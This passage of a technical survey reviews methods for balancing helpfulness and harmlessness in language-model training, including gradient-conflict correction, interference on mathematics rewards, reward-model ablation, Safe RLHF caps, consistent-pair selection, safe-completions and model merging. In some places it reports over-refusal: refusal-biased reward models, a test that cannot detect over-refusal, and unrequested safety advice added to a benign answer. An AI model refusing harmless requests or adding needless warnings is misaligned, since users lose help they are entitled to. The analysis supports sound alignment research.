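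The version with p = 2 is closer to a test of conflict correction, because its formula gives the same direction as PCGrad when two gradients conflict. This version did slightly better than the first on helpfulness and worse on harmlessness.

#### RACO

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts CAGrad to preference pairs in a method called RACO. Each objective has its own DPO loss and a weight that the developer chooses. RACO first combines the gradients using those weights, then calculates CAGrad's correction, which is another weighted mix of the same gradients. It caps each objective's weight in the correction at the weight the developer chose, so that a low-priority objective can't dominate the correction.

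In a small example from the paper, two objectives prefer opposite answers to every prompt, and the developer gives one 5% of the weight and the other 95%. Without the cap, CAGrad's first correction gives the low-priority objective 69% of the weight and points partly against the combined gradient, with a cosine of −0.46. With the cap, the cosine is 0.98.

| Method after 100 steps | Low-priority loss | High-priority loss | Weighted loss |
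|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weighted sum | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| CAGrad | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| RACO | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The plain sum gets the lowest weighted loss, which is what the developer asked for. The example's Pareto front can be calculated exactly, and all three results lie on it to within rounding. They are different tradeoffs between the objectives, and changing the fixed weights in the plain sum could have produced any of them. Chen and colleagues prove that RACO's limit points are critical points of the same weighted loss, so given enough steps, RACO has the same kind of target as the plain sum.

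Their larger experiments are more favourable to the method. For summaries of Reddit posts, the objectives were quality and brevity, and in 60% of the 92,858 pairs the better summary was also the longer one. On such a pair, the two DPO gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so any improvement in both objectives has to come from the other pairs. With unequal weights, the baselines generally improved the favoured objective at the other's expense, while RACO improved both.

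Chen and colleagues tested RACO on helpfulness and harmlessness using preference pairs from BeaverTails. They trained base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, and compared RACO with a weighted sum of DPO losses and with AMoPO, which adapts its weights during training. Overall, RACO reached better combinations of the two scores. When harmlessness had most of the weight, models trained with RACO were slightly less harmless than those trained with the baselines but much more helpful.

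In one prompt, a user planned to break the brakes on an annoying acquaintance's bike. With 80% of the weight on helpfulness, the weighted-sum model warned of serious trouble but then suggested that the acquaintance might be new to bike maintenance. The RACO model told the user not to do it and proposed talking to the acquaintance calmly. The researchers chose this example to illustrate their method, so it doesn't measure how often the models differed.

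GPT-5.1 also judged the answers, with instructions to put harmlessness first. With equal weights, RACO's win rates against the two baselines ranged from 47.00% to 71.08% across the four models. With 80% of the weight on helpfulness, they ranged from 53.01% to 76.51%. The percentages are consistent with a test of 83 prompts, the number used in the study whose evaluation procedure Chen and colleagues followed. With so few prompts, chance could move a win rate by about 11 points either way, so many of these results are compatible with a tie.

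The comparison is fairer than most because it varies the weights for every method, but RACO had an extra setting, c, to tune. The researchers tried several values and chose 0.4 for the instruction-tuned Qwen model, 0.7 for the instruction-tuned Gemma model and 0.8 for both base models. A similar search over the baselines' learning rates or penalty strengths might have narrowed the gap.

#### MGDA-Decoupled

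Vári-Kakas and colleagues divide each objective's gradient by that objective's current loss before calculating MGDA's weights, then apply those weights to the original gradients. An objective gets more weight if its loss is high relative to its gradient, which they treat as a sign that it is far from finished.

This gives up MGDA's guarantee that every objective improves. Suppose the losses in the earlier example are 0.2 for the first objective and 0.6 for the second. The method then weights them 40% and 60%, so the update is (−0.2, 1.2). Its inner product with g₁ is −0.2, so the first loss rises, whereas the plain sum would have left it unchanged.

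The researchers trained two small models with DPO on instruction following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. They compared the models' answers with the best answers in the dataset and measured the net win rate, the share of wins minus the share of losses. MGDA-Decoupled raised this rate by 2.3 points for Gemma and 4.7 for Qwen, while equal weights raised it by about 1.0 and 4.0 points.

MGDA-Decoupled beat equal weights on all four objectives for both models, sometimes by only 0.3 points. The researchers tested statistical significance only against the starting models, so the small advantage over equal weights could be noise. They didn't tune the weights or include harmlessness as an objective. They expect larger gains when objectives conflict more strongly. They also suggest that DPO may hide some conflict, because every objective's loss pulls the model toward the same reference model.

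#### Compute and memory

Correcting a conflict requires a separate gradient for each objective. For a model with 7 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, one gradient takes 14 gigabytes. If objectives share the same examples, each objective also needs its own backward pass (the calculation that produces a gradient). Liu and colleagues propose computing gradients for only a random subset of objectives at each step.

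Li and colleagues save memory in GAPO by using only the model's last-layer gradients, which might not reveal conflicts in earlier layers. Vári-Kakas and colleagues found that calculating the weights added negligible overhead with four objectives. Chen and colleagues ran their experiments on eight H200 GPUs but don't report how much time RACO added.

### How often gradients conflict

PCGrad does nothing unless gradients conflict, so its value depends on how often they do. *PiKE* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured this while pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model on text in six languages and a 750-million-parameter model on six kinds of English text. The cosine similarity between gradients seldom fell below −0.1 across languages and was mostly positive across kinds of English text. As expected, PCGrad performed about as well as simply mixing the data.

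The extra computation would be hard to justify in this setting. In slides on the same work, Li and colleagues estimate that earlier conflict-correction methods multiply the number of processors needed by the number of data sources. Their own method, PiKE, occasionally measures each source's gradients and samples more from sources with large, consistent gradients, which adds about 1.2% to training time. On the six kinds of English text, it raised average test accuracy to 47.6%, compared with 46.4% for equal shares.

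These measurements don't settle how often helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, because all the pretraining data served one objective, predicting the next token, and general knowledge of language helps with every source. Preference pairs can favor opposite answers to the same prompt, as they did for the Reddit summaries. But the ORPG team recorded no conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness when it simply added the gradients.

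Noise can also make a conflict look weaker than it is. A gradient from one batch is the true gradient plus random error. If the error is three times as long as the true gradient and independent for each objective, the measured cosine is on average only about a tenth of the true one, so a true cosine of −0.5 would appear as about −0.05. Noise can also make unrelated objectives appear to conflict. Their measured cosine is negative about half the time, and PCGrad would respond each time. Developers who want to know whether a correction is worthwhile should therefore average gradients over many batches before measuring the angle.

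Objectives can still compete when their gradients rarely conflict. When Li and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on English, Hindi and German, PiKE raised average accuracy from 27.5% to 28.7%, but the whole gain came from English and Hindi. German accuracy fell from 27.6% to 26.2%, and the model became much worse at predicting German text. A version of PiKE that gives more weight to sources with high losses avoided most of this damage and reached a slightly higher average of 28.9%.

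## How one objective can fall without gradient conflict

Interference occurs when training on one objective makes a model worse at another. Gradient conflict can cause interference, but interference can also occur when every measured pair of gradients agrees.

An objective can get worse even when no two gradients have a negative inner product. Without such conflict, a small enough descent step along any positively weighted sum of the gradients worsens no objective, but a larger step can worsen one. Adam can also change the direction of the step, because it rescales each parameter's update. Suppose two losses have gradients (1, 2) and (−4, 3). Their inner product is 2, so they don't conflict, and their sum is (−3, 5). If Adam cuts the second parameter's update to a quarter, the update becomes (−3, 1.25). Its inner product with the first gradient is −0.5, so the first loss rises.

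Averaging gradients over prompts can also hide a conflict, because two objectives may conflict on some prompts and agree on others. The gradients come from training prompts, whereas developers judge the model on new ones, where an objective can fall even if the training gradients don't conflict. Interference can occur even while an objective improves, if training on it alone would have improved it more.

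### Accuracy lost on mathematics problems

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, trained small models with reinforcement learning on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. They used 60% of the problems for training and 20% for testing. Each answer could earn three yes-or-no rewards:

- accuracy, for a correct final answer
- clarity, for a marked final answer and visible steps, such as a numbered list or words like "first" and "then"
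- conciseness, for being shorter than the average of all training answers so far

None of these is a safety objective. Lu and Jiang included a harmlessness reward in a separate experiment, but it came from a classifier that detects toxic language rather than help with harmful requests. The model scored 0.999 both before and after training, so that experiment hardly tests safety either.

They compared nine standard ways of weighting objectives, including fixed equal weights and MGDA, with a tenth method of their own. They counted an objective as suffering interference if it fell from its peak by more than the noise and more than 15% of its range while another objective kept improving. Across three models, 19 of the 30 runs showed interference, and accuracy was the objective that fell every time. Eighteen of these runs were on two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The instruction-tuned version lost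 accuracy under all ten methods, although under PAMA the loss was slight and the model had barely changed. With Qwen3-1.7B, only equal weights caused interference.

In the three models Lu and Jiang checked, the cosine similarity between the objectives' gradients stayed mostly non-negative and drifted toward zero, so it was little help in predicting that one objective would fall.

Accuracy might also have fallen because reinforcement learning is unstable even with one objective. To check this, the researchers trained the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B on each reward alone.

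| Rewards used | Final accuracy | Final clarity | Answer length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 2.0% | 3.0% | 989 |
| Accuracy only | 53.5% | 89.3% | 505 |
| Clarity only | 13.4% | 94.8% | 1,020 |
| Conciseness only | 0% | 0% | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 35.9% | 99.2% | 113 |

When trained on the accuracy reward alone, the model ended 5.9 points below its peak. With all three rewards, it ended 14.1 points below a lower peak, so most of the drop came from training on the objectives together. The answer lengths suggest that the conciseness reward caused much of it. That reward compares each answer with a running average, so the standard gets stricter as answers get shorter. Training on accuracy and clarity without conciseness would show how much clarity contributed.

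Other tasks followed a similar pattern. On a programming test, as the programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19, the share that worked fell from 56.5% to 42.4%. News summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4 and lost most of their content. But on easier, grade-school mathematics, accuracy and clarity both rose and stayed high.

### The covariance law

Lu and Jiang derived a simple condition for when an objective improves. Consider one prompt, and let p(y) be the model's current probability of giving answer y. Let s(y) be the combined score, a weighted sum of the answer's rewards. An idealized training step uses the current model as the reference and sets β to 1/η, so the exponential formula from the ideal case gives

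new p(y) = p(y) × exp(η s(y)) / Z.

When η is small, exp(η s(y)) is approximately 1 + η s(y), and Z is approximately 1 + η s̄, where s̄ is the model's average score. Dividing one by the other gives

new p(y) ≈ p(y) × [1 + η(s(y) − s̄)].

Answers that score above the model's current average become more likely, and answers below it become less likely. To find the effect on a single reward r, multiply the change in each answer's probability by r(y) and add up the results:

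change in average r ≈ η × Cov(r, s).

The covariance, Cov(r, s), is the average of r × s minus the average of r times the average of s. It is positive when answers that earn more of this reward also tend to have higher combined scores. To first order, an objective therefore improves if its reward has a positive covariance with the combined score across the model's own answers, and declines if the covariance is negative.

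In an invented example, a model gives each of two answers to a mathematics problem half the time. The long, correct answer earns only the accuracy reward, while the short, clear, wrong answer earns the clarity and conciseness rewards. With equal weights, the correct answer scores 1/3 and the wrong one 2/3, for an average of 1/2. The covariance between accuracy and the score is 0.5 × 1/3 − 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.083. With η = 0.3, accuracy should therefore fall by 2.5 percentage points, and the exact exponential formula also gives a fall from 50% to 47.5%. If accuracy had 60% of the weight instead, the scores would be 0.6 and 0.4, the covariance would be +0.05, and accuracy would rise.

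With two answers, fixed rewards and fixed weights, the higher-scoring answer always gains probability, so the sign of the covariance never changes. With a third answer, the sign can reverse. Suppose the model initially gives mostly a rambling wrong answer that receives no reward, and the weights are again equal. The table shows the model after different amounts of training, measured by the sum of η over all steps.

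| Training so far | Long and correct | Short and wrong | Rambling and wrong | Average score | Covariance for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% | 70% | 0.13 | +0.040 |
| 3 | 27% | 37% | 35% | 0.34 | −0.002 |
| 6 | 19% | 71% | 9% | 0.54 | −0.040 |
| 9 | 9% | 90% | 2% | 0.63 | −0.026 |

Accuracy first rises because the correct answer's score of 0.33 is well above the average. Once the rambling answers become rare, the average rises above 0.33 and the correct answer starts to become less likely, even though the rewards and weights haven't changed. In real training they can change too, since some methods adjust the weights, and an answer that counted as concise early on may later be longer than average.

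The covariance also differs from a pairwise test for conflict between objectives. For a weighted sum, it equals the objective's own weight times the variance of its reward, plus the other objectives' weights times their covariances with it. In the first row of the table, accuracy covaries negatively with both other rewards, but its own variance term is large enough to keep the total positive. An objective whose reward barely varies has too small a variance term to offset negative covariances in this way.

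### Where the law misses a fall

The law had mixed success in the experiments. In a test of instruction following, Lu and Jiang used a "helpfulness" reward that counts words, up to 150. Its covariance with the combined score was negative on 42% of training prompts, far more often than for the other objectives. Only helpfulness and conciseness declined, and conciseness had started at its maximum. Helpfulness fell by only 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across runs.

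On the mathematics problems, accuracy fell from about 50% to 36% even though its covariance was almost never negative, so the law can't explain the study's main example of interference. Lu and Jiang attribute the mismatch to the law being local, meaning it describes only a single update. But many small steps that each improve an objective should add up to an improvement, so something else must be involved.

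The derivation treats each prompt's probabilities as separately adjustable, but a real update for one prompt also changes the answers to others. Another possibility is that a model trained to be brief learns short answers to the training problems that don't carry over to new ones. The covariances come from 300 training problems, while the reported accuracy comes from 100 different ones. Comparing accuracy on the two sets during training would help test this.

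### Raising the weight of a struggling objective

Lu and Jiang turned the law into a correction method called COVER. For each objective, it measures the covariance between the reward and how strongly the update favors each sampled answer. If a moving average of this covariance is below a target, COVER multiplies the objective's weight by e^(rate × shortfall). For example, an average of 0.10, a target of 0.40 and a rate of 0.1 would raise the weight by about 3% in one step. The method never lowers a raw weight, although an objective's share of the total falls when another weight rises. It needs no separate gradient for each objective, so it adds almost no computation.

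On the base Qwen2.5-1.5B model, targets within the covariance's usual range made little difference. The covariance never reached a target of 0.40, so the weight on accuracy kept rising until it was 74% of the total. Final accuracy was 43.5%, compared with 35.8% for equal weights, but the conciseness score fell from 0.96 to 0.86 and answers grew from 116 tokens to 189. Lu and Jiang acknowledge that COVER protects accuracy but reduces conciseness. In their comparison of ten methods, COVER lost only 4 points from its peak on this model, but that was a single run. Over three runs with the 0.40 target, the average loss was 10.1 points, compared with 14.9 for equal weights.

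A higher fixed weight on accuracy might provide much of this benefit. Lu and Jiang tested fixed weights on the instruction-following task, holding each at its average under COVER. COVER scored higher than the fixed weights on following instructions (0.714 against 0.676) but lower on the word-count reward (0.729 against 0.764). This suggests that the timing of the weight changes affects the balance between the two rewards, but not that it improves that balance.

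COVER also reacts too slowly to a sudden collapse. It raised the weight on the summaries' content at every step, but this didn't prevent the collapse. In a 7-billion-parameter model, high targets sometimes failed to prevent a collapse in accuracy, and only a modest target of 0.10 reliably helped.

### Why some models lose accuracy and others don't

Larger models varied as much as small ones. Accuracy on mathematics fell from 67% to 51% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 51% in Ministral-8B, but rose from 31% to 80% in Qwen3-8B. To explain such differences, Lu and Jiang turned from single steps to whole training runs. Let V be the model's average combined score and V\* the best possible one. They give conditions under which

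½|∇V|² ≥ μ(V\* − V)

for some positive μ, where ∇V is the gradient of V. This is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. It guarantees a large gradient whenever the score is far from its best, so training can't stall at a poor solution. If μ is small or negative, the guarantee is weak or absent, and the model may settle for answers that satisfy only the easy objectives.

In their formula, μ grows with the odds that the model already gives the best answer. Those odds are about 0.01 if the model gives that answer 1% of the time and 1 if it does so half the time. μ also grows when the gradients from the tokens of a good answer reinforce one another. Models with different pretraining could differ in both respects.

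This explanation remains untested because calculating the quantities it needs takes too much compute for modern models. Lu and Jiang based a training method on it, but the method didn't produce the gains they wanted. They also point out that a large μ helps only the combined score, which can rise while one of its parts falls. Initial accuracy is also a poor guide, since Ministral started far more accurate than Qwen3-8B and did worse. Answer length fits the results better. Qwen3-8B's answers shortened to about 650 tokens, while those of Ministral and the other large models fell to about 100.

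### Reward models trained for both goals

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness data, its harmlessness data, or both. They used six base models of up to 1.7 billion parameters and three random seeds per setup, for a total of 54 reward models. The mixed models were trained on the same examples as the single-objective ones, so missing data can't explain the mixed models' shortcomings.

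To measure what mixed training lost, they took every test item that at least one single-objective model got right and calculated the share the mixed model also got right. That share averaged 57% on helpfulness tests and 62% on harmlessness tests. The mixed model retained simple preferences, such as choosing a refusal over an offensive reply, but did badly on tests where an answer looks helpful but isn't.

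These shares make the loss look worse than it is, because a single-objective model can score well on a test without any judgment. XSTest, for example, contains unsafe prompts, where the reward model should prefer a refusal, and harmless prompts that sound dangerous, where it should prefer an answer.

| Reward model | Correct when it should prefer refusing | Correct when it should prefer answering | Average |
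|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.7% | 5.8% | 52.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 11.5% | 91.4% | 51.4% |
| Mixed | 86.1% | 63.9% | 75.0% |

The harmlessness model almost always prefers refusals, and the helpfulness model almost always prefers answers. Each does better than the mixed model on the half of the prompts that suits its preference, but only the mixed model distinguishes the two kinds of prompt reasonably well.

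Tanwar and Atanasova then looked for the cause inside the networks. For each objective, they ablated the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on that objective's data by setting their activations to zero. In the harmlessness models, this lowered accuracy on harmlessness tests by 12 points on average and slightly raised it on helpfulness tests. In the helpfulness models, it lowered accuracy on helpfulness tests by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tests by about 5. They conclude that these neurons support one objective and often suppress the other.

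A simpler explanation is that ablation weakens whatever preference the model has. On XSTest, where guessing would score 50%, ablation moved the harmlessness model's score from 98.7% to 71.2% on unsafe prompts and from 5.8% to 32.8% on harmless ones. Both changes are moves toward guessing, although the first looks like a loss of harmlessness and the second like the release of suppressed helpfulness. Tanwar and Atanasova also found that the scores for preferred and rejected answers moved closer to zero after ablation.

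About half of the identified neurons were common to both objectives, compared with 30% in randomly chosen sets. Ablating the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered harmlessness scores by 10.0 points and helpfulness scores by 4.4. Ablating the neurons tied to only one objective lowered either score by at most 1.2 points.

They next copied the shared neurons' activations from each single-objective model into the mixed model, and scored how consistently the two sources moved the mixed model's accuracy in the same direction, from −1 (always opposite) to +1 (always the same). On harmlessness tests the score was −0.50, compared with +0.38 for random neurons. On helpfulness tests it was only −0.04, compared with +0.09 for random neurons.

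The experiments show that the shared neurons strongly affect the mixed model's choices and, at least on harmlessness tests, carry different information in the two single-objective models. Tanwar and Atanasova intervened only after training, so the experiments don't show that competition for those neurons caused the mixed model's losses. The results also varied between models. GPT-2 large barely responded to ablation when trained on one objective. Replacing activations with their averages instead of zero gave unstable results.

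### Capacity, shared features or exploration

The SmolLM2 reward models fit the explanation that interference comes from limited capacity. Each single-objective model was tested on held-out pairs of the kind it had trained on, and the mixed model trailed the average of the two by about 6 points at 135 million parameters, 4 at 360 million and 1 at 1.7 billion. Bai and colleagues also found that larger preference models tolerate mixing better. But in GPT-2 the gap didn't shrink steadily as models grew, and math accuracy still fell in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

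Comparing model sizes alone can't show whether capacity is the obstacle, because larger models also have better features for distinguishing prompts. A more direct test would train one network to reproduce the helpfulness model's scores on helpfulness pairs and the harmlessness model's scores on harmlessness pairs. If a network of the same size could match both on new pairs, capacity wouldn't be the obstacle.

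Two objectives can interfere when they rely on the same internal features, even if the network has room to separate them. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) reports that the overlap between a fine-tuning update and the parameters most important for safety predicts how much safety a model loses, even when the data look harmless. An experiment that changed the overlap during training would better test whether it causes the loss.

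*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) removes the part of each safety update that lies along directions tied to general ability. Ordinary safety fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on StrongREJECT, a safety test, from 44.8 to 90.5 but lowered its instruction-following score from 64.3 to 57.3. With two directions protected, the StrongREJECT score was 87.4 and the instruction-following score was 63.0. Removing two random directions instead would be a useful control, since it should not help if the update's overlap with the ability directions is what matters.

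Too little exploration can't explain the reward models' losses, because they learn from fixed pairs, but it could matter in the mathematics experiments. The exponential update only redistributes probability among answers that the model can already give. If the model writes a correct, clear and short solution once in 1,000 attempts, fewer than 1% of groups of eight samples will contain one. Training then mostly shifts probability among answers that satisfy only some of the objectives. Adding short correct solutions to the training data, with the model and rewards unchanged, would test this explanation. If accuracy still fell, too little exploration would not be the main problem.

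Some of the accuracy may be lost not because of these limits but because a small model needs more than 100 tokens to work through a hard problem. In that case, accuracy and conciseness form a real tradeoff. Sampling many short answers from the accuracy-only model would roughly show how accurate it can be at that length.

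## Constraints, data selection and model merging

Developers who use a fixed data ratio or fixed reward weights choose the values before training, see the resulting balance afterwards, and train again if they don't like it. AutoMixAlign adjusts the data mix during training, but toward targets taken from specialist models. Other methods let developers cap harm directly, change which answers count as good, or choose the balance after training.

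| Approach | What sets the balance | Who chooses it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed mixture | Data ratio or reward weights | Developers | Before training |
| Constraint | A cap on harm | Developers | Before training |
| Data selection | Which preference pairs stay in the data | Developers, using reward models | Before training |
| Safe-completions | A safety policy and the scoring of violations | Policy writers and developers | Before training |
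| Model merging | Each model's share in an average | Developers | After training |
| Adjustable weights | Weights supplied with the prompt | Whoever runs or uses the model | At each use |

### A cap on harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) maximizes helpfulness subject to a cap on harm. Crowdworkers label each answer as safe or unsafe, then rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. For the question "How to become a serial killer", they can rank a detailed answer first for helpfulness and a refusal first for harmlessness. Crowdworkers agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, but 61.65% when a single ranking had to cover both.

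A reward model learns the helpfulness rankings. A cost model learns the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, so its score is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. Ideally no answer would have a positive cost, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that for every answer. Dai and colleagues therefore cap the average cost. They train the model to maximize

(reward − λ × cost) / (1 + λ),

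along with the usual KL penalty. The multiplier λ gives harmlessness a nominal weight of λ/(1 + λ), and training adjusts it by the rule

new λ = λ × exp(α × λ × (average cost − cap)).

The team set the cap at −3 and α, which controls the speed of adjustment, at 0.04 in two of its three rounds of training. Suppose λ is 1 and the average cost is −1, which is 2 above the cap. One update raises λ to 1.08 and the weight on harmlessness from 50% to 52%. The weight keeps rising until the average cost reaches −3. If the cost falls below −3, the weight shifts back toward helpfulness.

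Over the three rounds, the share of harmful answers from Alpaca-7B fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and its helpfulness rose by 364 Elo points in human comparisons. These gains don't all come from the cap, because the researchers also used new preference data in each round and, from the second round, added prompts designed to elicit harmful answers from the latest model.

A more direct test compared the adaptive multiplier with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less, and of 5 or more, improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better than these but worse than the adaptive method, according to GPT-4's judgments.

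In theory, a fixed weight should do just as well, because in the ideal case with a KL penalty, fixing λ at the value where it would eventually settle gives the same best model as the cap. The adaptive weight's advantage must therefore come from training that doesn't reach the optimum, or from gaps between the fixed weights tested, such as the one between 1 and 2. Training again with λ fixed at its final value would help distinguish these explanations. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty in place of the adaptive one.

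A cap still saves developers from searching over weights, but a cap on the average cost allows some very harmful answers. If 95% of answers have a cost of −4 and 5% have a cost of +10, the average is −3.3, which satisfies a cap of −3. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two successors that address this problem. HC-RLHF replaces the cap on the average with a high-confidence safety guarantee, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

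The average cost also depends on the ratio of risky to ordinary prompts. Suppose a model's answers have an average cost of +1 on risky prompts and −5 on ordinary ones. With equal numbers of each, the overall average is −2, so λ rises. With three ordinary prompts for each risky one, the average is −3.5, so λ falls, even though the model answers every prompt as before. Developers who choose a cap must therefore also choose a mix of prompts. They also rely on the cost model, which classified 95.62% of test answers correctly in the first round but only about 85% in the next two.

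### Pairs on which the objectives agree

Developers can select data on which the objectives agree instead of reweighting objectives that conflict. *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through REWARD CONSISTENCY* (Xu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) defines a preference pair as reward-consistent if the preferred answer scores higher than the rejected one on every objective. In the public dataset HelpSteer2, 60% of pairs fail this test for helpfulness and harmlessness.

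Two objectives have aligned DPO gradients on a pair if they prefer the same response, and opposite gradients if they disagree, as with the Reddit summaries. Xu and colleagues prove a related result for two extensions of DPO and conclude that training on pairs where the objectives agree ensures improvement on every objective. That conclusion is too strong, because the proof deals with one pair at a time and so doesn't rule out interference between prompts, and because the reward models used to check agreement can be wrong.

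To test this, the researchers trained a Llama 3 model for harmlessness, then for helpfulness on different parts of another dataset, UltraFeedback.

| Pairs used for helpfulness training | Harmless answers | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.38% | 35.90% |
| All | 56.53% | 72.29% |
| Inconsistent only | 43.12% | 74.12% |
| Consistent only | 90.96% | 43.35% |

Training on the consistent pairs preserved harmlessness but produced only about a fifth of the helpfulness gain. Xu and colleagues suggest that the filtered dataset was too small. Alternatively, the inconsistent pairs may contain most of what the dataset teaches about helpfulness. Training on a random subset of the same size would help distinguish these explanations.

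Their full method, Reward Consistency Sampling, creates new pairs instead of only filtering existing ones. For each prompt, it samples eight new answers, adds the original two and scores all ten on every objective. From the consistent pairs, it picks the one with the largest gap on the objective that training currently targets. If training targets all objectives at once, it uses the gap in a weighted sum of the rewards, so developers still have to choose weights.

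In the same two-stage test, this method gave 84.42% harmless answers and a helpfulness win rate of 71.13%. Mixing the original harmlessness data into the second stage gave 76.53% and 63.72%. RSDPO-W, which also samples new answers but pairs the one with the highest average reward with the one with the lowest, gave 74.57% and 66.88%, so new answers alone don't explain the benefit. When Xu and colleagues trained for both objectives at once, their method beat training on the original dataset by an average of 23.07%.

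The harmlessness test contained only harmful requests, so it couldn't detect over-refusal. Adding safety advice may also raise the harmlessness score without making an answer safer. In one of the researchers' examples, a software developer asks how to get the most out of a GPT model. The request isn't risky, but the new preferred answer includes advice to respect ethical guidelines and avoid generating harmful content.

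Removing inconsistent pairs also removes examples of the hardest decisions. If one objective favors answering a request and the other favors refusing it, the developer has to decide which matters more. Without such pairs, the outcome depends on the reference model and on what the trained model generalizes from other prompts. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) compared a method that selects informative pairs, many of them conflicting, with a version that replaced the conflicting pairs. The results suggest that informative conflicts can provide useful supervision. Xu and colleagues propose keeping 5% to 10% inconsistent pairs where strict consistency is hard to achieve.

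### Rewarding safe alternatives

Objectives conflict more often when the only choices are to comply or refuse. OpenAI's safe-completions training, which Yuan and colleagues used for GPT-5, adds more choices. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to choose among three kinds of response:

- a full answer, when the request is harmless
- general guidance without operational detail, when the policy restricts the content but doesn't ban it outright
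- a refusal with a brief reason and constructive alternatives, when no part of the request is safe to fulfil

To create these examples, OpenAI gives a reasoning model the relevant safety policy along with the prompt. It then removes the policy from the prompt and trains on the resulting reasoning and answer.

Reinforcement learning follows, and its reward is the helpfulness score multiplied by the safety score. The helpfulness score also counts support for the user's underlying goals, so it rewards the kind of constructive refusal that Anthropic's early data lacked.

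The product of the helpfulness and safety scores has no adjustable weight, but the scoring still sets the balance between them. Suppose a fully helpful answer has a helpfulness score of 1 and a minor violation lowers its safety score to 0.8. Its reward is 0.8, higher than the 0.7 for a completely safe alternative with helpfulness 0.7. If the grader scored the same violation at 0.6, the alternative would have the higher reward. The balance also depends on the safety policy. OpenAI rewrote its rules on illicit behavior to focus on whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. The new rules allow a broad overview of well-known car theft methods, for example, but not actionable instructions.

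Yuan and colleagues compared two matched models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. They also found that safe-completions improved safety on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent is unclear, and kept it about the same on malicious ones. Safety fell slightly on malicious requests about illicit behavior, though the researchers believe those extra failures were less severe. Human reviewers rated a third fewer of the safe-completion model's answers as clearly unsafe.

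GPT-5 was also safer than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. On biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so the matched comparison is better evidence about the training method. *ALTSTEER* (2026) is more conservative. It keeps the boundary between answering and refusing but steers responses toward explanations and constructive alternatives.

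### Averaging separately trained models

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, object that fixed reward weights force engineers to choose a tradeoff before training. They instead train one copy of the same starting model on each reward, then average the copies parameter by parameter. For two models, the formula is

merged parameter = (1 − w) × first model's value + w × second model's value.

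If a parameter is 2.4 in the helpfulness model and 1.8 in the harmlessness model, a merge that gives the harmlessness model a weight of w = 25% sets the parameter to 2.25. Developers can test many values of w without further training, and the merged model takes no more compute to run than either original.

Averaging the parameters of networks trained separately from scratch usually fails, partly because the same feature can occupy different neurons in each network. Copies of one pretrained model start with their features in the same neurons, and fine-tuning changes the parameters relatively little. For such small changes, each reward may be close to a quadratic function of the parameters.

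A model with one parameter, θ, shows why this helps. Let the two rewards be −(θ − 1)² and −(θ + 1)². Training on each reward separately gives θ = 1 and θ = −1. Each model scores 0 on its own reward and −4 on the other. Averaging the models gives θ = 0, which scores −1 on both rewards, better than the two models' average score of −2. Training on a weighted sum of the rewards gives the same θ as averaging the models with those weights. With many parameters, the best compromises generally lie on a curve that straight-line averages only approximate.

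Rame and colleagues describe models as linearly connected if every reward along the line between them is at least as high as the matching average of the rewards at its ends. They rely on this as an empirical finding without a full theoretical guarantee. (Such connections are also evidence about path dependence.)

The researchers trained LLaMA-7B to write complete and factual summaries, and compared merging with separate training runs for each set of reward weights. They measured how far each method's front fell short of an ideal point (lower is better). Merging scored 0.367 on news articles, against 0.340 for separate runs, and 1.176 on Reddit posts, against 1.186. It therefore came close to the other method with only two training runs, rather than one for each set of weights. The researchers also tried a method for correcting gradient conflict but couldn't get it to work.

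These results provide little evidence about helpfulness and harmlessness, because the reward models in the assistant experiment all scored whether an answer was adequate. The objectives conflicted more in a test on locating objects in images, where training on small objects made the model worse at large ones. Averaging the models specialized for small, medium and large objects only recovered the starting model's performance.

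### Mixing data against merging models

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, compared three data-mixing methods against a range of model-merging methods. They used ten preference datasets that covered helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness in various combinations. For mixing, they trained one model with DPO on data from all ten. For merging, they trained five models on different groups of datasets and then merged the models.

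The best mixture selected data using a measure from *Hummer* (2024) of how strongly objectives conflict within a preference dataset. The best existing merging method, TSVM, breaks each model's parameter changes into directions, keeps the strongest and reduces the overlap between models before adding the changes together. Yang and colleagues' method, RESM, also tries to filter out noise and varies the number of directions it keeps in each layer. The table shows the average relative gain across the three objectives.

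| Method | Type | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportions set by rules of thumb | Mixing | +3.85% | +0.18% |
| Selection by a reward model | Mixing | +7.68% | +1.21% |
| Selection by conflict (Hummer) | Mixing | +10.16% | +1.53% |
| Plain average | Merging | +7.39% | +0.04% |
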